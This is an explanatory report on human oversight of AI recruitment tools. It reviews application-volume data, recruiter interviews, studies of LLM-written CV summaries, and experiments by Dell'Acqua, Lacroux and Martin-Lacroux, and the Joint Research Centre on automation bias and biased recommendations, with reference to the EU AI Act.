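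In Infor.pl's *Kiedy algorytm skanuje bazę 1000 CV i wybiera 50 profili* ("When an algorithm scans a database of 1,000 CVs and selects 50 profiles"), two managers at the Polish staffing firm Smart Solutions HR describe a recruiter under time pressure who simply approves the 50 profiles. They call such oversight illusory. The article presents this as a breach of the AI Act, which is a stronger claim than the wording of Articles 14 and 26 supports. The managers' remedy is sounder. They want recruiters to have the time and knowledge to question the selection criteria and check why the system dropped a profile, and they accept that hiring will take longer.

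### How many applications there are and how long they take

Application numbers have risen in several countries, though the figures aren't directly comparable. In the Australian state of Victoria, the average vacancy drew 32 applicants in June 2025, up from 14 in the first half of 2022, according to the Victorian Government's *The number of applicants per job vacancy is increasing*. The number of applicants employers considered suitable grew more slowly. ISE, a British body for employers of graduates, reports that applications per graduate hire rose by an average of 14% in 2025 and ranged from 69 in the legal sector to 290 in retail, consumer goods and tourism.

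Recruitment software companies report higher numbers, based on their own customers. Axios (2026) reported that Ashby counted roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. According to HR Dive, Employ's average was 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 a year earlier.

Application volume is more uneven than these averages suggest. Metaview, another vendor, found a mean of about 181 applications for jobs opened in 2025 and in 2026, but a median of only 26 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. JobScore's *Applicants Per Job* reports that two thirds of the company's customers averaged 100 applications or fewer per job in 2025, while a fifth averaged more than 200. Reading 45 applications at three minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, which is less than the recruiter in the example spends on the shortlist alone. An employer with that many applicants can't plausibly say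 that volume was the reason nobody read Ana's CV.

Figures for Europe are scarcer. Recruiting Headlines' *Employers Prioritize ‘Efficiency’ in Hiring Plans* reports data from the software company iCIMS for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where openings rose 13%, applications 11% and hires 1%. Applications per opening therefore fell slightly, while applications per hire rose by about 10%.

The best measured evidence on how many applications employers look at comes from freelance work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com and used employers' clicks to estimate which applications they had considered. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7, but the number that employers considered rose only from about 12 to about 17. Tailored applications also stopped predicting whether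 a freelancer would complete the job successfully. These employers were buying one-off tasks for $30 to $250, and a company filling a permanent post has more reason to read more of its applications.

How long recruiters spend on each application is much less clear. Alvarez and colleagues describe HR officers who aimed for one minute per candidate, but no one timed them. Logs from the job site Jobindex, reported in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), show that recruiters viewed an average of 105.7 CVs per job, but not how long they spent on each.

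Ashby's figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications* gives an average of seven hires per recruiter per quarter. At 291 applications per hire, that is about 2,000 applications a quarter, or just over 100 hours of reading at three minutes each. This would take about a fifth of a full-time recruiter's working time, before any interviews. That is heavy but possible, unlike reading the 2,404 applications for one position at a pymetrics client, which would take 120 hours. The report behind Ashby's productivity figure attributes the recovery in hires per recruiter partly to more aggressive filtering.

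### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, asked how recruiters experience their role when they work with generative AI. Between September and December 2025, they interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States and had used generative AI in hiring, for about an hour each. They found 19 of the participants by searching LinkedIn and writing to 560 people there. They coded the transcripts by theme and compared what participants said about their control with how they described their work.

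Participants overwhelmingly said that they made the decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But another, whose office used an AI tool for the first screening, said she did not need to double-check whom it filtered out. A third had an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates by itself, and she moved these on to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the software did only what she told it to.

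They had also handed over much of the preparation to AI, which drafted job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised the interviews. One director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item did not belong in it, and got unsuitable rankings. A recruiter who put AI summaries in candidates' files for the hiring manager said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. In both cases a person made the final choice, but relied on criteria or information that nobody had checked.

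Not everyone worked like this. One participant did not trust AI for screening, and another wanted none in interviews. Surati and colleagues relied on what people remembered and were willing to say, and did not observe any decisions, so the study cannot show how many suitable applicants were missed because of these habits. A survey that Axios reported suggests that recruiters may be less sure about the tools than about their own role. Only 21% were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates.

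Some of the recruiters had also become suspicious of CVs that matched the advert too well, because they assumed a chatbot had written them. Ana could have raised her score by copying the advert's wording, but a recruiter might then have held it against her.

### When a summary replaces the CV

If the recruiter reads a summary of Ana's CV, they review the summary instead of the CV. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries change with the applicant's name. They built 1,073 artificial CVs, paired them with real job adverts and had four language models write nearly a million summaries. Each CV appeared under eight names, chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

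The factual sentences stayed largely the same when the name changed. The assessments were also similar on average, but a small share changed markedly. For one application for a chief executive's post, the model's assessment cited "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under another. The second wording suggests that the applicant has already run an organisation, while the first suggests only the ability to do so.

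To see whether this mattered, the researchers had two language models score applicants for suitability from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. Two names on the same CV led to different decisions in 8.8 to 10.2% of comparisons when the models saw only the assessing sentence, 2.9 to 5.6% when they saw the CV, and 4.4% when they saw the whole summary. On average, the full summary was about as stable as the CV. But it was less stable in the cases where the assessments varied most. In those cases, scores based on the full summary differed by two points or more 15.2% of the time, against 7.2% for scores based on the CV.

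No group consistently gained or lost from the assessing sentence, so an audit that compares average results for men and women, or for ethnic groups, would probably miss the problem. Recruiters would miss it too, because they see only one summary of each applicant, under one name. Most of the large changes occurred where the model also wrote a noticeably different assessment when run again with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest generating each summary twice and sending the unstable cases to a person. Leaving out the assessing sentence would be simpler for an employer.

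The models in the study date from 2024, the CVs were artificial and no recruiter took part, so the percentages may not carry over to current products. The factual sentences can also do harm that this design could not detect, since a summary that omits Ana's six years in payroll would omit them under all eight names.

### The case for tools that handle volume

A strong argument for tools that sort applications is that recruiters without them do not read everything either. The employers on Freelancer.com considered about 12 of 29 applications even before the surge. In the illustrative example, a recruiter reading applications in random order would need to read about 350 of them, and spend more than 17 hours, to find the 35 suitable people that the tool shows her in two and a half hours. If she then stopped, she would also leave 65 suitable people unread.

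A tool can also bring forward people whom recruiters would otherwise overlook. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters received a report on an AI-led interview, while the control group relied mainly on a CV score. Candidates shortlisted by recruiters with the report did better in a final interview with a manager who did not know which group they came from. Their pass rates were 54% and 61% higher than the control group's rates of 37.9% and 28.6%, though the second experiment had only 70 finalists. Both experiments measured the quality of the people who got through, so they could not show how many suitable applicants the process had turned away.

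The strongest objection is that the same applicants can go unread at one employer after another. If employers chose which applications to read at random, a suitable applicant passed over by one would have a fresh chance at the next. A scoring tool repeats its mistakes about a person, and several employers may use the same model, as was the case for 42 of the pymetrics models. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections followed the pattern expected if each employer decided independently. They estimate that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications through pymetrics to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions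 were independent.

The unread applicants may also come disproportionately from one group. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The parity ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) was therefore 0.90, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. A recruiter who sees only the recommended applicants for one of these positions can't notice the disparity.

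The case for a hard cut-off is therefore good when a vacancy has thousands of applicants and poor when it has 45. Between these extremes, it depends largely on how the employer uses the time saved. In the example, the tool saves 47.5 hours, and reading a tenth of the rejected applications would take a tenth of that time.

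## When recruiters follow a recommendation and when they override it

A recruiter with 45 applications could read them all in an afternoon but may still rely on the scores and leave some CVs unopened, because reading takes time and rarely changes the decision if the scores are usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off and tests it on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, approving a score without reading the CV is sensible for the recruiter, though it may be bad for the employer.

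### Reading a CV as a choice about effort

In the model, an applicant is either suitable (quality *q* = 1) or unsuitable (*q* = 0). Before seeing any score, the recruiter thinks that the applicant is suitable with probability *p*. The system then gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and higher signals point towards suitability. How strongly they do so depends on the system's precision, *a*, which is 1 or more. (The formula for the value of review used the same letter for the share of correct recommendations.)

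Signals *s* have the density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ among suitable applicants and *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ among unsuitable ones. At *a* = 1, both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As *a* grows without limit, signals bunch near 1 for suitable applicants and near 0 for unsuitable ones, so the signal comes closer to separating the two groups perfectly.

By Bayes' rule, the recruiter's belief after seeing the signal (the posterior) is

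P = *p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*p*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹).

The recruiter gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If she makes an effort, she always finds the right answer, but the effort reduces her payoff by *C* (between 0 and 1/2) to 1 − *C*. If she doesn't, she chooses the likelier answer, which is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, so she doesn't read when she is nearly sure either way.

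Suppose that half of the applicants are suitable (*p* = 1/2) and that *C* = 0.2. She then reads a CV only if the posterior is between 20% and 80%. If *a* = 2, an applicant with a signal of 0.3 has a posterior of 30%, and she reads the CV. With a more precise system (*a* = 4), the same signal gives 7%, and she rejects the applicant unread. About 93 in 100 such applicants are unsuitable, but if Ana is one of the other seven, her rejection is a mistake that nobody discovers.

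The lowest signal at which she reads, *t*, solves (*t*/(1 − *t*))ᵃ⁻¹ = *C*/(1 − *C*), which is 1/4 here. By symmetry, she also doesn't read above 1 − *t*. The recruiter and system together can make a mistake only where she doesn't read, when a suitable applicant falls below *t* or an unsuitable one falls above 1 − *t*. Each of these errors has probability *t*ᵃ within its group, so the overall error rate is also *t*ᵃ. A system that decided alone, inviting everyone above 0.5, would be wrong in 0.5ᵃ of cases.

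| Precision *a* | System alone is wrong | CVs the recruiter reads | Pair is wrong, if reading is always right | Pair is wrong, if reading is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 90% | 1.4% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 60% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The fourth column shows Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result, that a better system can lead to worse decisions. As precision rises from 1.5 to 2, the system's errors fall by ten percentage points, but the errors the recruiter and system make together nearly triple because the recruiter stops reading 30% of the CVs. The pair does worst at a precision of about 2.3, where the system alone is right 80% of the time. Beyond that, the pair does better again because the system's improvement outweighs the drop in the recruiter's effort.

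In the same column, the pair always beats the system alone by a wide margin because Dell'Acqua, to keep the mathematics simple, assumed that effort never fails. The last column instead assumes that a careful reading gives the right answer nine times in ten, whatever the signal. Reading is then worth less, so she reads only when the posterior is between 30% and 70%. A weak system still makes the pair somewhat less accurate than she would be alone, since without it she would read everything and be wrong 10% of the time. But once the system is right in about three quarters of cases, improving it also improves the pair's accuracy. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that accuracy would be J-shaped, not U-shaped, in this more realistic version, but maintains that the basic tension remains.

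The model's prediction depends on which part of the curve real systems are on. The two imperfect systems in his experiment were right 75% and 85% of the time. With *C* = 0.2 and perfect effort, the model gives them nearly equal pair errors of 4.0% and 4.1%. With *C* = 0.1, the better system produces the worse pair (1.6% error against 1.0%). With *C* = 0.2 and 90% reading, it produces the better pair (9.1% against 13.0%). The model shows that the paradox is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

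In the model, algorithm aversion can only help, because a recruiter who underrates the system reads more CVs and reading always gives the right answer. If reading is right only 90% of the time, aversion can hurt, since she would lose accuracy by overruling a system that is right 93% of the time. If only one in ten applicants is suitable, as in the example with 1,000 applicants, a neutral signal of 0.5 leaves a 10% probability that the applicant is suitable, and she rejects the CV unread. At *a* = 2 and *C* = 0.2 she would open only CVs with signals between about 0.69 and 0.97, so she hardly ever reads the CVs of applicants whom the system has marked down. In the model, a wrong rejection is also no worse for her than a wasted interview.

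### Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters through an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour. All had at least a year of recruitment experience, and 89% were based in the United States. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite the applicant. They were to consider only mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The applications came from the OECD's survey of adult skills, PIAAC, in which participants take a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right decision for every applicant.

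He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups. One worked without AI. The others received yes/no advice from a system that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that simply reported the test result. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their system was. They judged four applications without advice and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Only the remaining 32 applications counted towards the results. He excluded 19 people who had failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

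The table adds his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters clearly followed the system more when it was better, but the time they spent fits the idea of "falling asleep at the wheel" less well. Those with the 85% system took about as long as those without any AI, and the 1.4-second difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Those with the 75% system took an extra ten seconds. So the weaker system seems to have made people more careful than usual, while there is little sign that the better one made them careless. The number of sections they opened in each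 application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

The evidence for a difference in decision accuracy is weak. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two imperfect systems, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the weaker system led to better decisions rests on the 10-point measure, which gives most credit for decisions that are both right and confident. On that measure the gap is about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls), and it may reflect people's confidence as much as their choices.

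Dell'Acqua's results by period give little support to his further claim that recruiters with the weaker system learned to work with it and improved. These recruiters' advantage over the group without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

### Collins's objections

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post, compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the AI alone, a comparison the working paper leaves out. The 85% system alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by around ten points. Those with the 75% system were as accurate as the system alone would have been. Even the recruiters with perfect advice only matched the accuracy of the 85% system alone, because they rejected about 15% of recommendations that were practically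 always correct. Collins concludes that recruiters should stay out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Based on the accuracy and adherence figures, recruiters with the 85% accurate system appear to have overridden about half of its wrong recommendations and a fifth of its right ones. They were thus 2.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but under the formula for the value of review, they needed a ratio above 5.7 to improve on the system. The same calculation for the 75% system gives a ratio of about 3, which is the break-even point. But it also implies that recruiters caught about 95% of that system's mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided. These estimates are rough because the adherence figures come from a regression.

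Collins also objects to how the two systems were described. Recruiters read that the better one performed "very well", with "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one performed "well", with "some mistakes". The company was "very pleased" with the candidates the better system recommended and "pleased" with those from the weaker one. Any of these phrases could have caused the effect. Collins suspects that the accuracy percentages did not, because people rarely react differently to numbers in that range. The eight practice recommendations could hardly have taught recruiters the difference, since the better system would be expected to make 1.2 mistakes and the weaker one 2. If the wording caused the effect, an employer could get the extra care by describing a good system more soberly, without using a worse one. Collins doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he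 is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

The popular account of the study goes well beyond these results. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI "became lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment" and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. But recruiters with the 85% system were slightly more accurate than those without AI, though not significantly so, and the experiment did not test whether anyone lost skills. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* is a summary from the HBS AI Institute, at Dell'Acqua's own institution. It repeats that the group with the weaker system outperformed the group with the better one, but doesn't mention how narrow the margin was or how the better system would have performed alone.

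The study still seems to be a working paper. The institute's summary and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article in *Management Science*, both cite it as one. In 2024, Collins called for a replication that would mix the phrases in different combinations, but none of the experiments below does this.

His advice to remove the recruiter also goes further than the experiment supports. The recruiters had one criterion, and they saw little that the system could not also use. Ana's recruiter may know that "salary administration" means payroll, which a maths test would not measure. An employer also rarely knows that its system is right 85% of the time, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human in any case. But these recruiters were competent and paid to be accurate, and on average they did not improve on the recommendations, which counts against the assumption that such people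 will.

### Recruiters who distrust the software and follow it anyway

Two French experiments measured what recruiters think of advice from software separately from what they do with it. The earlier one, reported in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022), recruited 694 people from an online panel who take part in hiring at their companies. About half had at least three years of hiring experience. Participants read an advert for an HR manager and two invented CVs, one that matched the advert exactly and one that was noticeably weaker, then scored both CVs and chose one.

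A control group received no advice. The others saw a recommendation either from the head of a recruitment agency or from "HR Predict", an invented start-up whose software ranked the applicants by how well they matched the job. Half of these recommendations were for the weaker CV.

Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the software, by about 0.4 points on a 9-point scale, even when the expert was wrong. But the software's wrong advice affected their choices more. Without advice, 36% put the weaker CV first. This rose only to 40% when the expert wrongly recommended that CV, but to 55% when the software did. Correct advice from either source did not significantly widen the gap between the scores participants gave the two CVs.

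This looks like automation bias, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about calling it that because more than a third of the control group also preferred the weaker CV. The two CVs were evidently hard to tell apart, and people who are unsure have good reason to listen to advice. Participants may also have assumed that the software had noticed something they had missed. That assumption is reasonable when the system is good, but a recruiter who makes it cannot be relied on to catch a poor system's mistakes.

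The later experiment gave 746 participants advice from an AI and a human at once. Lacroux and Martin Lacroux (2023) summarise it in *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection* and give the figures in their slides, *Comment l'intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?* ("How artificial intelligence is changing recruitment practices").

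| Advice | Share who chose the better CV |
|---|---|
| None | 64.6% |
| Software and expert both right | 79.9% |
| Software right, expert wrong | 59.7% |
| Software wrong, expert right | 50.0% |
| Software and expert both wrong | 48.3% |

Recommendations helped a good deal when the software and the expert were both right. But when the software was wrong, adding an expert who was right raised the share of correct decisions by less than two points, and participants did no better than a coin toss. They nevertheless rated their trust in that expert at 7.14 and in the software at 6.44. In the paper's analysis, when the two disagreed, wrong advice did significant harm only if it came from the software.

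The gap between the two kinds of conflict (59.7% against 50.0%) could be due to chance if the five groups were about equal in size, with around 150 people each. The earlier experiment is stronger on this point because its gap between wrong software and wrong expert (55% against 40%) was statistically significant. Both experiments used invented CVs and an online panel, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong choice.

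Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that conflicting advice may tempt people to think less, or that participants gave the answers about trust that they considered respectable because AI in hiring is a sensitive subject. Either way, an employer learns little about automation bias by asking recruiters whether they trust the software. Such a survey would not have identified the participants who sincerely reported some distrust and then followed the wrong advice.

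### Whether experience or personality protects against bad advice

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether experienced recruiters are better at spotting a wrong recommendation. In Dell'Acqua's, the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience were more inclined to depart from the AI's recommendations. With the 75% system, they gained 3.1 points over comparable recruiters without AI, while the less experienced gained 0.4. With perfect advice, where any deviation is a mistake, the experienced gained 10.9 points and the less experienced 16.8. Familiarity with AI advice in recruitment had a similar effect. Recruiters who reported it spent 16 extra seconds per application with the 75% system, more than twice the extra time the others spent.

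So experience made recruiters override recommendations more often, which helped when the system was poor and hurt when it was very good. But the groups compared were small, with only 49 less experienced recruiters spread over four conditions. The recruiters were also grouped by how they described themselves.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux calculated experience from years in recruitment and the number of applications people usually screen. More experienced participants were more likely to put the weaker CV first after the software had wrongly recommended it. Participants who rated their own judgement above the software's were also more likely to do so, and this rating was the strongest predictor. Their confidence apparently did not lead them to check the advice. More conscientious participants were less likely to follow the wrong recommendation, with odds about 28% lower for each point on the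 conscientiousness scale.

Extraverted participants reported somewhat more trust in the software's wrong advice and anxious participants somewhat less, but both correlations were weak (about 0.2), and neither trait predicted which CV participants chose. A general tendency to trust automation strongly predicted trust in this software. People who already used such tools at work trusted it less.

An employer should not select reviewers on this basis. The questionnaire measured five traits with ten items, and its reliability was low. The model explained only a small part of the differences between people, and Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux give its sample as 156 in the text but 287 in the table. The safer conclusion is that neither study found experience to be a general protection. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence and training in people who oversee a system, and many employers will be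 tempted to cite years of service as evidence of both.

### What newer studies add

Recent research with HR professionals mostly examines what they look at, what they understand and what they think of AI recommendations. *The application of AI in digital HRM* describes an experiment with prototype dashboards in which decision-makers paid more attention to applicants whom the AI had ranked higher. The paper calls this a status quo bias. The effort model gives another explanation when suitable applicants are scarce, since a recruiter then has little to gain from reading the lowest-ranked CVs.

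A reviewer can also read everything on the screen and misunderstand it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany either a plain recruiting dashboard or one that explained its recommendations, for example by listing the most important features. They measured how managers perceived the explanations separately from how well they understood them, and the title indicates that the two did not always match. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, so it is not enough for a manager to find an explanation helpful.

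Studies of attitudes repeatedly find that recruiters value transparency and human judgement. In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020), 135 recruitment professionals each made 20 choices between candidates with different recommendations, and they gave more weight to a colleague's opinion than to an algorithm's. In *AI no matter what?*, Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) found that recruiters weigh benefits such as efficiency and consistency against the loss of human judgement and unclear accountability, and that their trust is based on transparency. Given the French experiments, it would be unwise to use such answers to predict how recruiters will treat a particular score.

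Attitudes may have more influence on whether recruiters consult a system at all. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex decide for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's list, often based on the job's sector and how difficult it seems. Recruiters who skip the list override all of its recommendations without seeing them. The experiments above can't capture this because they showed everyone the advice.

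*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, warns that human review "is not a cost-free oracle" and proposes an experiment that has yet to be done. It would compare at least four arrangements: people alone, people with a bare prediction, people with a prediction and supporting evidence, and people with a system that passes doubtful cases to them or asks for more information. Researchers would measure accuracy, decision time, how often reviewers correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. Collins's critique suggests also testing the system alone, because without that comparison nobody could have seen that Dell'Acqua's recruiters worsened the better system's results.

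One question in the same review is whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups of applicants than for others. Dell'Acqua and the French researchers did not design their experiments to answer it. To study this, Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, deliberately gave 528 people recommendations that favoured applicants of one race.

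## Experiments with biased recommendations

An employer rarely knows which of its tool's recommendations are biased, so it can't easily tell whether recruiters correct the bias or pass it on. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately building bias into the advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in 2023 with HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, before Wilson and colleagues did so in the United States. The European professionals mostly decided for themselves, while the American participants largely copied the advice. In both experiments, though, biased advice shifted people's choices toward the bias.

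### How the Joint Research Centre set up its experiment

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited applicants so that choices in the experiment would have real consequences. In February 2023, 528 people from the general population of Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four single-digit numbers. They got 61 sums right on average, and each person's number of correct sums was the "job performance" that an employer would later pay for. They also gave their age, gender, nationality, education and income, and answered five questions that the researchers turned into an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence. In a parallel lending experiment, the same people decided how much of a loan they would pay back.

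The researchers then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" model used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model used the same data without gender and nationality. The researchers dropped these two characteristics after a standard method, which gives some training examples more weight than others, didn't work well enough for both at once. Dropping them reduced the hiring model's accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%. A model that answered "no" for everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.

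The model was "fair" only in a narrow sense. It still used income, which often differs between men and women, and the researchers warn that correlated characteristics can reintroduce discrimination. It also used age, although EU law restricts age discrimination in employment.

The participants were 1,411 professionals, 706 in HR and 705 in banking. The researchers excluded about a third of the HR professionals who started the experiment because they failed the comprehension questions. Participants first stated how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality. A group of 460 participants had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one.

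Participants with a system saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade. Users of the generic system could see an applicant gain a plus for being a man. They also read in the instructions that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Users of the fair system read that relying on it would ensure that they did not discriminate. Both groups were free to ignore the grades.

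The HR professionals earned four points for each correct sum by an applicant they had hired, minus a wage of 100 points (€4.30).

### Weak adherence and a shift in who got hired

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the same team's conference paper on the experiment, reports that participants chose the applicant whose overall grade was two steps above the other's only about 55% of the time. Always following the system would have produced 100%, and choosing at random 50%. Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered beforehand.

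The advice did not help the HR professionals find better workers either.

| Average number of correct sums | Generic system | Fair system | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the applicants they chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| By the applicants the system recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |

The results without AI did not differ significantly from choosing at random. At the experiment's exchange rate, always following the generic system would have earned a participant only about €0.84 more, and always following the fair one about €0.22 more. Even these gains may be overestimated, because the applicants were the same people on whom the researchers had trained the models. The researchers did not keep a separate test set because they wanted to use all their data for training.

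Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This preference came from the HR professionals, although they had leaned towards men in the preferences they stated beforehand. Participants in banking showed no gender preference. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared.

The conference paper reports that the generic system turned the preference for women into one for men. The 2025 report repeats this in its summary, but its detailed analysis found that the system reduced the preference for women overall, with a reversal among male participants. The separate grade for gender had only a marginal influence on choices. It is therefore less certain than the summary suggests that biased advice reversed professionals' preference for women.

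The result for nationality is firmer. The generic system graded Germans higher, and participants who used it chose Italians less often. Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Italian or German participants shifted more. The fair system, which ignored nationality, did not change German participants' existing bias against Italians.

Advice that has little influence on single choices can still change the overall result if it usually points the same way, so a low adherence rate does not prove that a biased tool is harmless. In an invented example, participants choose between a man and a woman 100 times and pick the woman 53 times. They then get a system that recommends the man in 80 of the pairs and the woman in 20. If a recommendation raises an applicant's chance by just five percentage points, participants would choose the woman about 38 times in the 80 pairs and 12 times in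 the 20, or 50 times in total. If it raises the chance by ten points, the total would be 47.

### Reviewers' own preferences

Participants who had stated a preference for Italian or female applicants were more likely to choose them, whether or not they had an AI system. Only 17% of participants considered gender irrelevant, and only 10% considered nationality irrelevant. German and Italian participants tended to describe an ideal applicant of their own nationality.

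Gaudeul and colleagues also tested an idea of the economist Khan, who argued in 2023 that unbiased advice could make a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more effectively. Suppose that a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and that a manager hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. If accurate software tells the manager these values, he hires the man. Without the software, the manager has to guess, and he might hire the woman because he estimates her quality at 8 and the man's at 5.

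The experiment showed no sign of this effect, as participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with a system as without one. The researchers find this reassuring, but the test was weak because Khan's argument requires the reviewer to become better at judging quality, and advice did not improve these participants' choices.

### Whether the participants were averse to algorithms

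The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. The label fits in one respect, since most of them rejected advice that would have earned them more. But an HR professional who lost 22 cents by ignoring the fair system may not have cared. Participants' choices without AI were no better than chance, so they probably had little idea who would be good at adding up numbers, and a plus or a minus from an unfamiliar system may not have convinced them that it could predict this. No group received the same grades from a human adviser, so the experiment can't show whether participants distrusted the machine or disregarded advice in general.

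The results for Italian applicants show that the machine also influenced participants. In the same paper's introduction, the researchers say that both problems are relevant, because participants moved towards the discriminatory advice and also overrode the fair advice to suit their own preferences. That describes the behaviour better than either label. Earlier research they cite calls this selective adherence. Police officers, for example, tended to trust a system's recommendations when they confirmed the officers' own professional judgement.

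Participants had little insight into how fair the system was or how much it influenced them. Those given the discriminatory system rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair system, even though the instructions had told them what it did. Participants who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to have followed its recommendations. The French experiments had shown a similar gap between reported and actual reliance.

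This result raises doubts about Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies heavily on reviewers' understanding of a system's limits. The professionals treated the two systems alike even though they had received a plain warning, passed a comprehension check and could see the grade for gender on the screen. Adherence was close to chance, which left little room for a difference to show, so the result does not prove that warnings are useless. But it suggests that providers should not assume a warning works just because users have read it.

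### The interviews

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each and had them repeat some of the choices while thinking aloud. Seven of them, all Italian, also joined group discussions.

Participants distinguished between their own prejudices, their organisation's and society's. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a Joint Research Centre summary, says more bluntly that professionals often put company interests before fairness.

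Participants were happy to use AI to process data, less happy to use it to guide a decision, and least happy to use it to judge "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They believed they could judge individual cases better than a system could, although the experiment's results gave little support for this. They also complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations.

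Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals, and people who agree to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Still, their loyalty to the employer points to a weakness in human oversight that better software would not remove. Under the AI Act, oversight is meant to protect applicants' rights, but the person doing it works for the employer. If the payroll manager says he wants someone "who fits in with a young team", Ana's recruiter may override a good recommendation to please him. She may also accept a biased one because it gives him the kind of person he usually hires.

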